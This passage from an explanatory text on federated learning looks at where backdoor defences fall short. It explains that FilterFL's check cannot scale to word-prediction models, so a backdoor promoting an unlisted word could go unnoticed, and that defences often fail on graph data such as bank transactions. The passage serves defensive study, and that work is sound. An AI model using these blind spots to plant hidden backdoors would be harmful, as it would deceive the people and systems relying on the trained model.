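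Having many classes is another obstacle. A word-prediction model effectively has one class for each word in its vocabulary. With 10,000 words, FilterFL's second stage would involve 100 million combinations per training step. The server would have to focus on a short list of words an attacker might want to promote, such as brand names, and could miss a backdoor that promotes any other word.

Graphs, such as networks of bank transactions, pose a similar problem because a link between two accounts either exists or does not. Zhu and colleagues report that existing defences are often ineffective on complex graph data. In their own method, clients clean the global model themselves. This is an alternative for such data, but it is not evidence that a loss test on synthetic graphs would work.
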